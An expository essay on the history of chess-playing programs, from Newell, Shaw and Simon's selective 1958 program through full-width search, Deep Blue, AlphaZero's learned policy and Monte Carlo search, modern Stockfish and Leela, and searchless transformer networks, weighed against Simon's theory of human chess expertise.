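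## Whether strong chess machines needed selective search

Newell and Simon estimated that human players examine about a hundred positions per move. They also expected that strong chess programs would have to search selectively, because the full tree of moves grows too fast for any computer to get far into it. Programmers tested that expectation over the next forty years.

### The 1958 program

In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw, a programmer at RAND, described a chess program that usually goes by their initials, NSS. They built it around goals. The version they described had three that worked: keeping the material balance, controlling the centre and developing the pieces (getting them off their starting squares). At each turn the program does the following:

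1. List the goals that matter in the current position, the most important first.
2. Generate moves that serve each goal. For the centre, these are two-square advances of the d-pawn and e-pawn, and moves that prepare such an advance.
3. Analyse each of these moves separately, looking for replies that would damage any of the goals, and give the move one score per goal.
4. Play the first move whose scores reach a set standard. If none does, play the best move found.

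Suppose the program considers pushing a pawn to d4 to serve its centre goal, but its analysis shows that Black can take the pawn without losing anything in return. The program rejects the move because it loses material, however much it would have helped in the centre, and goes on to the next suggestion. Shannon's formula instead adds all the advantages together, so a large enough gain elsewhere could make up for the pawn.

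Simon called step 4 "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". He had introduced the idea to explain how people and firms make decisions when they cannot compare every option. A minimax program has to compare all its base moves to find the best, while a satisficing program can stop after one if that move is good enough. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it considers the moves and on how high the programmer sets the standard.

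NSS examined far fewer than 100 branches per move, so its search trees were as small as a grandmaster's. It still needed more than an hour per move, according to the Dr. Dobb's article *Computer Chess*, and it played badly. Berliner (1974) wrote in *Chess as Problem Solving* that the programs of the late 1950s could hope to beat only beginners. NSS was hardly a fair test of selective search, because it had three goals and none of them concerned attacking the king. But it did show that a small tree is no use without the knowledge to choose which moves to include.

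Newell, Shaw and Simon drew a better argument for selectivity from comparing two earlier programs. One, written at Los Alamos, examined every legal move to four plies on a reduced board of 36 squares. The other, by Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM, considered only seven moves at each position, which gives 2,401 (7^4) final positions after four plies. Both took around ten minutes a move and played about equally badly, so selection had not yet produced better play. But searching two plies deeper would multiply the selective program's work by 49, and a full-width program's work on a normal board by about 900.

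Alpha-beta pruning weakens this argument. With ideal move ordering, two more plies multiply the full-width program's work by only about 30. The selective program's factor also falls, to seven, so it keeps an advantage. But the full-width program's work now grows more slowly than the selective program's did without pruning. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, points out that the same 1958 paper already described a form of this pruning.

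### The forecast and the Turing lecture

On 14 November 1957, at a banquet in Pittsburgh, Simon gave a speech that he had written with Newell. In the printed version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". Hans Berliner, a strong player who later became world correspondence champion, had read about the NSS chess program. He recalls in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page that he laughed, because he saw nothing in the program that could lead even to master level.

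Ten years later the best program was Mac Hack, written at MIT by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues. It was selective too, keeping at most 15 moves at each of the first two plies and fewer after that. It reached class C, just below the median for tournament players.

By then there was also some evidence for full-width search. In 1966 and 1967 a selective program from Stanford played a four-game match by telegraph against a program from a physics institute in Moscow. The Stanford program considered at most four moves at the first ply, three at the second, and two at each of the third and fourth. The Moscow program considered every legal move. It drew the two games in which it searched to three plies and won the two in which it searched to five. Four games are weak evidence, but nothing in them suggested that selective search was worth its risks.

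Newell and Simon returned to the subject in October 1975, in their lecture for the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. They argued in the lecture, published in 1976 as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, that all problem solving by machines or people involves search, but that "amount of search is not a measure of the amount of intelligence".

They illustrated this with algebra. To solve 4x + 3 = 2x + 11, a program could try numbers until the two sides were equal. Or it could use the fact that the answer must have the form "x = something", and remove the terms that don't fit. It subtracts 2x from both sides, then 3, then divides by 2, and gets x = 4. This is still a search, since each step produces a new expression to test, but the search tree has a single branch. On this view, a problem is hard because a solver that knew nothing about it would need a lot of search.

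In the lecture, Newell and Simon applied the same reasoning to chess. Programs of the time built trees of up to a million branches, while grandmasters seldom went beyond a hundred. Newell and Simon thought this was more because grandmasters considered few moves at each position than because they searched less deeply. They accepted that brute force could in theory produce good chess, but thought the modest results so far made it "a much less promising direction" than it had once seemed, and called this an important empirical finding. They also thought that matching human experts would probably require a very large store of knowledge, like the master's 50,000 patterns.

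They gave the lecture in Minneapolis, at the annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. The association also held its computer chess championship in Minneapolis that year, and a full-width program won it.

### Why programmers stopped selecting moves

The winner was Chess 4.4, from Northwestern University. Its predecessors, up to Chess 3.6, had searched selectively and won the first three championships, from 1970 to 1972. They scored the legal moves in a position with a crude evaluation function and explored only the few that scored highest. They used the same function to evaluate the positions at the end of the search.

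David Slate and Larry Atkin thought this program played at a low class C level, and they expected a run of humiliating blunders to expose its weakness at any moment. In a 1977 chapter reprinted as Slate and Atkin (1988), *Chess 4.5*, they explain why they started again in 1973. In passages quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they say that their method of picking plausible moves sounded reasonable and resembled what other programs did, but that they had built up "profound dissatisfactions" with it over the years. After a suggestion from the psychologist Peter Frey, they replaced it with full-width search, which they described as "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm".

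Small errors in selecting moves compound over a long line. If a program keeps the right move in 95 per cent of positions, it will keep every move of a ten-ply line only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). Its misses would also cluster in the most important positions, because a crude evaluation function gives low scores to sacrifices. To select moves reliably, the program would need an evaluation function good enough to make much of the search unnecessary.

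Robert Hyatt and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with Blitz, which had also started as a selective program. Marsland reports that the time Blitz saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk. The program could stop discarding them once it ran on a Cray supercomputer, and as Cray Blitz it won the 1983 world computer championship.

It is hard to tell how much of the Northwestern program's later success came from full-width search, because Slate and Atkin changed much else in the rewrite. Chess 3.6 was so disorganised that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in the listing. The new program was easier to improve, and it used two techniques that make a full-width search much faster. It stored positions it had already evaluated, in case it reached them again by another order of moves. It also searched the whole tree to one ply, then two, then three, using each result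 to put the likely best moves first in the next search, because alpha-beta pruning works best with that ordering. The second technique looks rather like the progressive deepening de Groot described in human players, except that the program goes back over every line instead of just one.

### Berliner's objections and the case for small trees

Berliner had meanwhile gone to Carnegie Mellon University for a doctorate, with Newell as his supervisor and Simon on his committee. He was also the master in Chase and Simon's memory experiments. In his 1974 thesis he argued that chess programs had hardly improved since 1968 because their whole design was near its limits.

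His most serious objection was what he called the horizon effect. A program that stops searching at a fixed depth misses anything that happens even one ply later. Suppose a program playing Black has a trapped bishop, which White will capture on the fourth ply of a five-ply search. The program finds that if it first attacks White's queen with a pawn, White must respond to the threat, which delays the capture to the sixth ply. Because the search ends at the fifth, the program treats the bishop as safe and gives up the pawn. On the next turn it faces the same loss and may give up another. Extending the search until all captures are over, as Shannon had proposed, does not solve the problem, because the program can still use delaying moves to push the loss beyond the end of its search.

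Berliner thought programs should find ideas by analysing the position and use search only to check them. His program, CAPS-II, derives its moves from a description of which pieces guard or block which others. When a line turns out badly, it identifies what caused the damage and considers only earlier moves that would have dealt with that cause.

CAPS-II had a branching factor between 1.5 and 3 and could search to ten plies, twice as deep as the best programs of the day. Even with three moves per position, a ten-ply tree has only 59,049 final positions, compared with over 52 million in an unpruned five-ply tree with 35 moves per position. CAPS-II solved some deep combinations that other programs could not, but it missed some that a shallow full-width search would have found. Berliner admitted that it did not play good chess even by the standards of 1974.

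David Wilkins's PARADISE, written at Stanford in the late 1970s, is the best evidence that small search trees can work. It contained about 200 rules that recognised tactical features, such as a piece that is the only defender of another, and turned them into plans. A plan then guided the search for several plies, so the program did not have to analyse each new position from scratch. PARADISE typically examined tens or hundreds of positions. It did well on 100 problems from a standard collection of combinations and found wins as deep as 19 plies, when full-width programs could search perhaps six to eight.

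That is strong evidence that knowledge can replace a great deal of search. MATER had shown this only for forced mates, whereas PARADISE could also win material. But PARADISE worked only in sharp positions where the side to move had something to find, so it could not play a game. Like Fine's readers, it in effect had a hint that a combination was there. Berliner and Wilkins also had to code their programs' chess knowledge by hand, and a program with 200 rules about attack still loses if it has none about endgames. A full-width search has no such gaps within its depth, so it will find a trapped queen or a back-rank mate that no programmer thought to describe.

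The limit that Berliner saw proved temporary. In 1976 Chess 4.5, running on a faster computer, won all five of its games in a California tournament against players rated from 1693 to 1784, a result that surprised its programmers. By 1985 Berliner himself was leading the team behind Hitech, a machine with custom chips for generating moves.

### What another ply is worth

The two approaches competed at the 1980 world computer championship in Linz. Chaos, one of the last selective programs, tied for first place with Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Labs with special circuits for searching. Belle won the playoff convincingly. Marsland thought this was the clearest evidence yet that a program can more than make up for knowing less about chess by searching deeper.

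The playoff alone is weak evidence. Chaos had beaten the full-width Chess 4.0 at the 1974 championship and had matched Belle over the rest of the Linz event. Belle also had much faster hardware, so its win does not show which method makes better use of the same machine. The longer record is more persuasive, since Belle earned a US master rating in 1983 and no selective program had come close to one. Marsland was not biased towards brute force, as he had spent years on his own selective program, Awit, whose best result was a tie for second place.

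Thompson measured the effect of search depth by playing versions of Belle against each other that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. The deeper version won heavily. Such matches probably exaggerate the gain against human opponents, because both versions evaluate positions the same way and the deeper one finds exactly what the other misses. Dr. Dobb's gives estimates of up to 250 rating points per ply for weaker programs and about 100 above master level.

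These figures show why brute force kept improving. Searching one ply deeper takes about six times as much work. If computers double in speed every two years, a program gains a ply roughly every five years, which adds between 20 and 50 rating points a year without any new ideas about chess. The actual rate was about 40 points a year. The magazine's author extended that trend and predicted, some years in advance, that a machine would catch up with the best human player in 1997.

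### Deep Blue

On 11 May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the last game of a six-game match that had been tied. According to Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, Kasparov had never lost an official match before. Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, which graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, Simon's university, built in the 1980s.

Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, later reported that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second during its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, or about 23 billion in three minutes.

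| Player or program | Positions examined per move |
|---|---|
| NSS, 1958 | Far fewer than 100 |
| Gobet's masters, position A | 58 |
| PARADISE, about 1980 | Tens or hundreds |
| Deep Thought, 1989 (three minutes) | 135 million |
| Deep Blue, 1997 (three minutes) | 23 billion |

Deep Blue typically considered every legal move to a depth of about twelve plies. A twelve-ply tree with 35 moves per position has 3.4 × 10^18 lines, so even Deep Blue skipped nearly all of them. It did so mostly through alpha-beta pruning, not because the lines looked bad.

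Beyond twelve plies, Deep Blue's search was selective. When one move turned out to be much better than all the others, leaving the player no real choice, Deep Blue searched that line further, sometimes to more than twice the normal depth. The Simons' 1962 procedure also followed forced lines a long way, but it drops a quiet attacking move without looking at it. Deep Blue had to search the alternatives before it could tell that a move was forced, and it still searched the other lines to the basic twelve plies.

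Deep Blue also used a lot of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function had about 8,000 features, and grandmasters had helped to prepare its openings. This partly fits the claim in Newell and Simon's Turing lecture that an expert machine would need a large store of knowledge. But Deep Blue used its features mainly to judge positions it had already reached, so its knowledge did not make the search tree small. In Chase and Simon's theory, by contrast, a master's patterns suggest which moves to consider.

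Deep Blue's win over Kasparov is ample evidence that a machine could play at world championship level while searching a tree hundreds of millions of times larger than the ones in de Groot's protocols. It is only weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player, because the six-game match was decided by one point.

### Two claims about selectivity

The results refute the claim that a machine can match human play only by selecting moves as people do. Newell and Simon had judged brute force impractical, not impossible. That judgement proved wrong, and it had begun to fail before they gave the lecture. Efficient machines may still gain from selection. *Modern Chess AI Whitepaper* (2026) describes today's engines as combining broad coverage of tactics with extensive selectivity.

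Deep Blue's search of 23 billion positions is not evidence against the claim that human players search selectively, which rests on what players say and do. If anything, Deep Blue makes the human achievement look more dependent on knowledge. Suppose Kasparov examined 500 positions per move. If Deep Blue were limited to 500 positions, it would search about ten plies less deeply and, at 100 points or more per ply, lose at least 1,000 rating points. Kasparov had to make up for those ten plies somehow, and he could hardly have done so by searching more.

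Simon did not treat the machines' success as a defeat. *The Game of Chess* (1992), a chapter he wrote for a handbook of game theory with Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written a strong Canadian chess program, described search and knowledge as partial substitutes. Chess is trivial for game theory in principle, since minimax applied to the whole tree gives perfect play. Neither people nor computers can do that in practice, so the interesting question is how each copes with limited computation. A fast machine can manage with less knowledge than a slow human searcher needs, so a brute-force champion was unsurprising on this account.

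Simon was less convincing about the forecast. The Dr. Dobb's article describes its author asking him about it in the 1960s. Simon seemed embarrassed, but said he had meant ten years of effort by a field that he expected to attract more people. This explanation can't be checked, since nobody has counted the effort. It also doesn't fit how the forecast came true, because full-width programs depended on faster hardware, which extra programmers in 1960 could not have supplied.

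The same author guessed that Simon would be unhappy to see brute force win, but Berliner recalled in the Chessprogramming wiki that Simon rooted vehemently for the computers, even for Deep Blue, which did not play in the style of cognitive psychology. Berliner also recalled that Simon defended the forecast as a way of pushing the field towards a goal.

### How tournaments favored brute force

Researchers often called chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use as a convenient experimental animal. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that the choice of chess shaped research in artificial intelligence, just as the choice of the fruit fly shaped what geneticists studied. Computer chess had annual public tournaments with a clear winner, which rewarded any method that won games, whether or not it taught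 anyone how people think. Increasingly, that method was deeper tree search. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, describes the same change, from studying the human mind to pursuing playing power, judged by victories over the best players. John McCarthy, whose students had written the program that lost to the Moscow program, complained in 1997 that it was as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies to race.

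The Northwestern team's experience supports part of this. Slate and Atkin had to prepare for a tournament every year, so they kept patching a design they disliked. Full-width search suited this schedule because a new computer made the program stronger immediately. A program like PARADISE might need many more years of work before it could play a whole game, and it would lose every tournament until then.

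The absence of a strong selective program by 1997 does not prove that nobody could have built one. It may partly reflect how little work went into the approach after 1980. But the tournaments were not biased against selective programs, which made up most of the field in the 1960s. The Northwestern program was still the reigning champion when its programmers gave up selective search because they could not make it reliable. Neither Berliner nor Wilkins solved that problem for the whole game.

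After Simon's death in 2001, Berliner wrote that the programs of the 1970s had lacked the ability to learn. Masters learn their patterns, he argued, whereas the programmers had to enter and adjust everything by hand, and no one could keep track of so much detail. He pointed to Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, a neural network that had become a top player by playing millions of games against itself. He thought doing the same for chess would be much harder, and after the success of brute force he doubted that anyone would try.

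## How learned patterns came to steer search in chess engines

Berliner had doubted that anyone would try to build a chess program that learned by playing against itself. DeepMind built one in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) described the program, AlphaZero, which began with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. It trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised chips and played 44 million games. AlphaZero uses what the network learned to choose which moves to search, and Chase and Simon had proposed that masters use chunks in the same way.

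### One cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a position and produces two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each legal move. The other is a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which estimates how the game will end for the side to move. The program uses both to choose a move:

1. Start from the position on the board and pick a move by the selection rule given below. Do the same in each position that follows, until the line reaches a position the search has not seen before.
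2. Run the network on that position to get its value and the probabilities of its moves.
3. Add the value to the running average of every move along the line, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves.
4. Go back to the board and repeat.
5. When time runs out, play the move the search has tried most often.

This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, and each trip from the board is called a simulation. It uses averages, whereas Shannon's minimax rule uses the single best or worst number. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the network's mistakes tend to cancel out over many positions, while minimax can carry the largest mistake back to the board. But averaging also makes the search slower to respond to a refutation. If a move has averaged +0.5 over 100 simulations and the search then finds a reply that makes it worth −0.8, the average takes another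 30 simulations to fall to +0.2.

During training, AlphaZero plays both sides and runs 800 simulations for each move. After each game, it adjusts the network's value for each position towards the actual result, and the policy towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves. If the network gave a move a probability of 1 per cent and the search spent half its simulations on it, the network will give that move a higher probability in similar positions. The next search then starts from better probabilities and produces better proportions for the network to learn from.

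Chassy and Gobet use the term "compiled search" for a master's memorised openings. AlphaZero's policy is also a kind of compiled search, but the program did the searching itself and can apply the result to new positions.

### The selection rule

For each move in a position, the search calculates

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest score. Q is the average value of the positions reached through the move, and P is the move's probability from the policy. N counts the search's visits to the position, and n counts how many of those went on to this move. The constant c sets the weight of exploration. In AlphaZero it starts at 1.25 and rises very slowly.

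Everything after Q is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves the network likes and shrinks as the search tries them.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 80, 19 and 1 per cent. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every simulation through A return +0.20 and every one through B return +0.10, keep c at 1.25, and count an untried move as a draw (Q = 0). After 100 visits to the position, one to evaluate it and 99 to go on to a move, the search has reached this state:

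| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 88 | +0.20 | 1.25 × 0.80 × 10 / 89 = 0.112 | 0.312 |
| B | 0.19 | 11 | +0.10 | 1.25 × 0.19 × 10 / 12 = 0.198 | 0.298 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 × 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

The next simulation goes to A. C's bonus keeps growing with √N while the search simulates other moves. After a little over 400 visits, C has the highest score and gets its first simulation.

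If the network values the position after C at −0.30, the search doesn't try C again until about 6,700 visits. If C is a sound sacrifice and keeps returning +0.60, every simulation from then on goes to C. After about 380 of them, C has overtaken A, and AlphaZero will play it.

### Postponing a move instead of discarding it

The older selective programs could never recover a good move once they had discarded it. AlphaZero's policy can be wrong about a move by a factor of fifty, as with C, but correcting the mistake takes a few hundred simulations, or less than a hundredth of a second at AlphaZero's speed.

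Soft pruning lets the search examine unlikely moves in the position on the board, where every simulation begins. A position eight plies deeper may get only a few dozen visits, so a move there with a probability of 1 per cent goes unexamined, just as if the program had discarded it.

A similar problem arises in training, where each search stops at 800 visits. With a probability of 0.5 per cent, C would need about 1,300 visits before its first simulation. The network would then learn that C is not worth searching, and could keep overlooking it permanently. To prevent this, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the probabilities of the base moves during training, so that it occasionally tries a move it rates as bad.

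How long the search waits before trying C also depends on how good the best known move is. If A were a forced win, with an average of +1, the wait would be about 6,500 visits. The candidate masters who found the smothered mate and missed the shorter one behaved a little like this. In both cases, a good move reduces the search for others, most strongly when there is least to gain. But C's bonus rises automatically, and nothing in the experiments suggests that human players have a similar mechanism for moves that have never come to mind.

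### The matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero's opponent was Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main contest for chess programs. In 2018 DeepMind published a second, larger match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
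| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |

AlphaZero scored 57 per cent in the longer match, equivalent to a lead of about 50 Elo points. It also won a match in which it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and searched about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish searched.

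Silver and colleagues call this "arguably a more humanlike approach to searching" and trace it to Shannon's 1950 paper. AlphaZero searched a smaller tree than Stockfish but did no less calculation, because its network required far more calculation for each position than Stockfish's evaluation formula did. It ran on the same number of ordinary processor cores as Stockfish, plus four chips built for neural networks.

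AlphaZero and Stockfish 8 both searched selectively rather than by brute force. Stockfish 8 used alpha-beta search with many heuristics for cutting the tree. One of them, null-move pruning, lets a side pass its turn. If that side's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the program assumes that a real move would be good enough too and drops the branch. Programmers had written and tuned these heuristics, whereas AlphaZero had learned which moves to favor.

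AlphaZero might have won because its policy chose better moves to search, or because its value estimates better judged the positions where the search stopped. The result doesn't show which. Stockfish's later development partly answers the question, since its programmers adopted only the learned evaluation of positions.

### Engines in 2026

Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the last of the handwritten evaluation code, and a neural network now evaluates every position. The network is very small compared with AlphaZero's. A move changes only a few squares, so the program updates part of the calculation instead of starting again. According to the notes for version 18, Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, about four times Deep Blue's speed.

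This network produces a value but no policy, so Stockfish decides what to search with heuristics, such as first trying good captures and quiet moves that have worked well elsewhere in the same search. Like many chess programs, it gives moves later in the order a shallower search first, so it too postpones moves more than it excludes them.

At 500 million positions a second, a full-width search with ideal alpha-beta pruning would reach a depth of about 14 plies in three minutes. Stockfish, which searches selectively, routinely reports depths of more than 30 plies, although many branches stop well short of that.

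Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero, kept both the policy and the value. Its early networks, like AlphaZero's, were convolutional, so each square exchanged information only with its neighbours at each step. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps to reach a1 in such a network, which made these networks weak at spotting long-range ideas. Leela now uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which any square can use information from any other in one step. Its policy alone is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than the best convolutional network's.

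The gain is smaller in the complete engine. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) played 2,000 games between versions of Leela with the two kinds of network. The transformer, which has 191 million parameters, added a little over 100 points. Draws between strong engines compress such differences, but if search and knowledge are partial substitutes, as Simon and Schaeffer held, better patterns should also help a program less when it can search.

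Stockfish is still the TCEC champion, with twelve titles in a row. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it won the 29th season, played from January to April 2026, by beating Reckless 59 to 41. Reckless is a newer engine that also uses alpha-beta search. Leela missed the final for the first time in many seasons. It had lost the previous final to Stockfish by 57.5 to 42.5, almost exactly the margin by which AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2018. Leela has won shorter TCEC events against fields that included Stockfish, such as the eleventh TCEC Cup, where it beat Stockfish in the final.

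The best chess program in the world therefore uses learned patterns to judge positions and mostly handwritten rules to select moves. A learned policy is evidently not the only way to get superhuman play. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had rescored with one of Leela's networks, so Stockfish's learned patterns come partly from an engine that searches the way AlphaZero does.

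### How much of this is Simon's theory?

AlphaZero comes closest to the theory in how it selects moves. It runs its policy, which it learned from earlier games, on every new position in the tree, much as Chase and Simon thought masters recognise patterns in each position they imagine. Gobet and Jansen's earlier program CHUMP also chose moves by learned patterns, but it had no search to correct them.

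AlphaZero's evaluations also fit Gobet's view of masters fairly well. Unlike the 1962 procedure, AlphaZero can stop searching at a quiet position and estimate who will win.

Each AlphaZero simulation also follows very nearly the procedure that Newell and Simon described for progressive deepening, a similarity that Silver and colleagues do not mention. The simulation starts from the board, follows one line to a position the program can evaluate, updates the evaluation of the first move and returns to the board. Q also makes the search return to moves that have turned out well and leave those that have turned out badly, as Newell and Simon's club player tended to do. The main difference is memory, since AlphaZero stores the entire tree and the club player remembered little more than an evaluation of each move.

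AlphaZero's search tree is far too large to fit Simon's theory. In a quarter of an hour, a master examines perhaps a hundred positions, while AlphaZero, at 60,000 a second, examines 54 million. Only its training searches, at 800 simulations each, come anywhere near the several hundred positions that strong masters probably examine when play is complex. By Newell and Simon's test, AlphaZero almost certainly does not think like a person.

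AlphaZero's experience is equally inhuman. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would finish about 110,000, one four-hundredth of AlphaZero's total.

AlphaZero is good evidence that patterns learned from play can steer a search to very strong moves, which nobody had shown before for the whole game of chess. Like the Simons' mating procedure, it demonstrates a sufficient mechanism, but it doesn't show whether masters use the same one. Masters examine far fewer positions than AlphaZero does, which suggests that they get much more out of each position or rely on something the program lacks.

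The Dreyfus brothers could also claim some credit. Their last two candidates for how intuition works were neural networks and reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero combines them. Its network takes the whole board as input and uses no hand-written rules. But it combines information from neighbouring squares layer by layer, which is closer to Gobet and Chassy's idea of small patterns combining into large ones than to an unanalysable whole.

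### Whether AlphaZero's concepts are human ones

The comparison with Simon's theory would be stronger if the network had learned the same things as human players. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human concepts in the network. These ranged from having both bishops to king safety and Stockfish 8's overall evaluation. For most of them, the researchers took 100,000 positions from human games, recorded the activity in each of the network's 20 layers, and looked for a weighted sum of that activity that predicted the concept's score in new positions.

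They measured success by r², which is 0 for a prediction no better than always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect one. For predictions of Stockfish's evaluation, r² exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. Many concepts started to become readable around step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. Early in training, the network's values depended mainly on material, and king safety and mobility became more important later, which is also the order in which human beginners tend to learn.

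In the twelve worst mismatches where the prediction favored White more than Stockfish's evaluation did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can leave out a half-finished exchange because its search will finish it, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The network also detects whether the opponent is threatening mate, so it looks at least one move ahead before the search begins, which blurs the line between recognising and searching.

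Most of the concepts that McGrath and colleagues could not find in AlphaZero's network involved pawns. This makes it harder to equate the network's patterns with chunks, because pawn chains were among the most common chunks that Chase and Simon found in Berliner's recall. The method may have missed these concepts because it favors sums that use few of the network's numbers, and pawn structures spread over many squares. The concepts that it did find do not show that AlphaZero has chunks either, since king safety and mobility are more like the general principles that Holding emphasized than like particular pieces on particular squares. Being able to read a concept from the network also does not prove that the network uses it to choose a move.

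In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for chess knowledge in AlphaZero that people lack. They first fed the network 17,184 positions from its own games and as many from human games, and counted the independent directions in which its activity varied. In a late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, a difference of 5 per cent, although the raw positions varied about equally. The extra directions may represent new ideas, or the network may make finer distinctions among positions from its own games because it trained only on those.

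The researchers looked for particular concepts by comparing lines that AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected and extracting the patterns of activity that distinguished them. They then tried to teach each pattern to an earlier, weaker version of the network. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and a test of novelty removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, leaving about 17 of every thousand.

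In one of the resulting positions, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and continue attacking on that side. AlphaZero retreats its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side. Schut and colleagues gave such positions to four of the world's best grandmasters, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and then tested them on new positions, where they found AlphaZero's moves more often than before. With only four players, some of that improvement could come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. The researchers suspect that grandmasters miss these moves because experience has taught them which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero learned its own associations from scratch.

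## Whether a neural network can play expert chess without search

AlphaZero uses its learned patterns to guide a search, so its results do not show how well it would play on the patterns alone. Researchers can test this by switching off the search and playing the move the network rates highest. Psychologists cannot test pattern knowledge as purely in people, because they cannot stop a master from looking ahead.

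### A network trained on Stockfish's scores

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024) took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The researchers then trained transformers, the largest with 270 million parameters, to predict the score from the position and the move.

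The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. That usually takes about 30 runs, close to the 35 positions that de Groot's grandmasters visited in position A. But the grandmasters explored a few moves in depth, while the program scores each move once, without generating the opponent's replies.

Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to predict Stockfish's best move directly, with one run of the network per position. These were about 490 Elo points weaker than small networks that scored every move. The gap was about 250 points when both kinds were trained on the same number of examples.

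The network did not get its results by memorising positions. Fewer than 15 per cent of the positions in a set of new games had appeared in its training data, and most of those were from the opening. Only 1.3 per cent of the test puzzles had appeared in the training data.

In 174 blitz games against people on Lichess, the large network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached only 2299. They suggest the gap may exist because people resign lost positions that a program would play on, because programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and because people and programs rarely play each other, so the two rating scales may not match. *CHSM8* (2026) rates the same network at 2505, based on games against Stockfish.

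Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, describe such networks with the word "master" rather than "grandmaster". Online ratings are well above tournament ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time limits. Their caution is reasonable, because a person playing blitz has little time to search, while playing fast does not weaken the network.

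The program on Lichess also had some help, including from a search engine in games that the network had in effect already won. The network takes in only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule for that. They had also recorded every forced mate found by the search engine, Stockfish, as a 100 per cent chance of winning, leaving out the number of moves to mate. The network therefore could not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. So when the network rated its top five moves all above 99 per cent, the program checked them with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's ratings agreed, played the move Stockfish rated highest among them.

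### What a small search adds

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search. Without search, each program can either play the move its policy ranks highest or use its value output to evaluate the position after every legal move. The puzzle column gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles that each program solved completely.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
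|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| DeepMind's transformer | Score for each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

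A search of 400 simulations is tiny for a chess engine, and probably about as large as a strong master's search in a complex position. It added 566 Elo points to Leela's policy, enough to score 96 per cent against the policy alone, and 693 to AlphaZero's. DeepMind's transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish it had learned from.

Better networks have since narrowed the gap a little. In a tournament on nearly the same scale, Monroe and colleagues rated Leela's newer transformer at 2374 when it played the move its policy ranked highest and 2466 when it chose by evaluating the position after each legal move. The first method uses less than a fiftieth as much computation per move as DeepMind's largest network.

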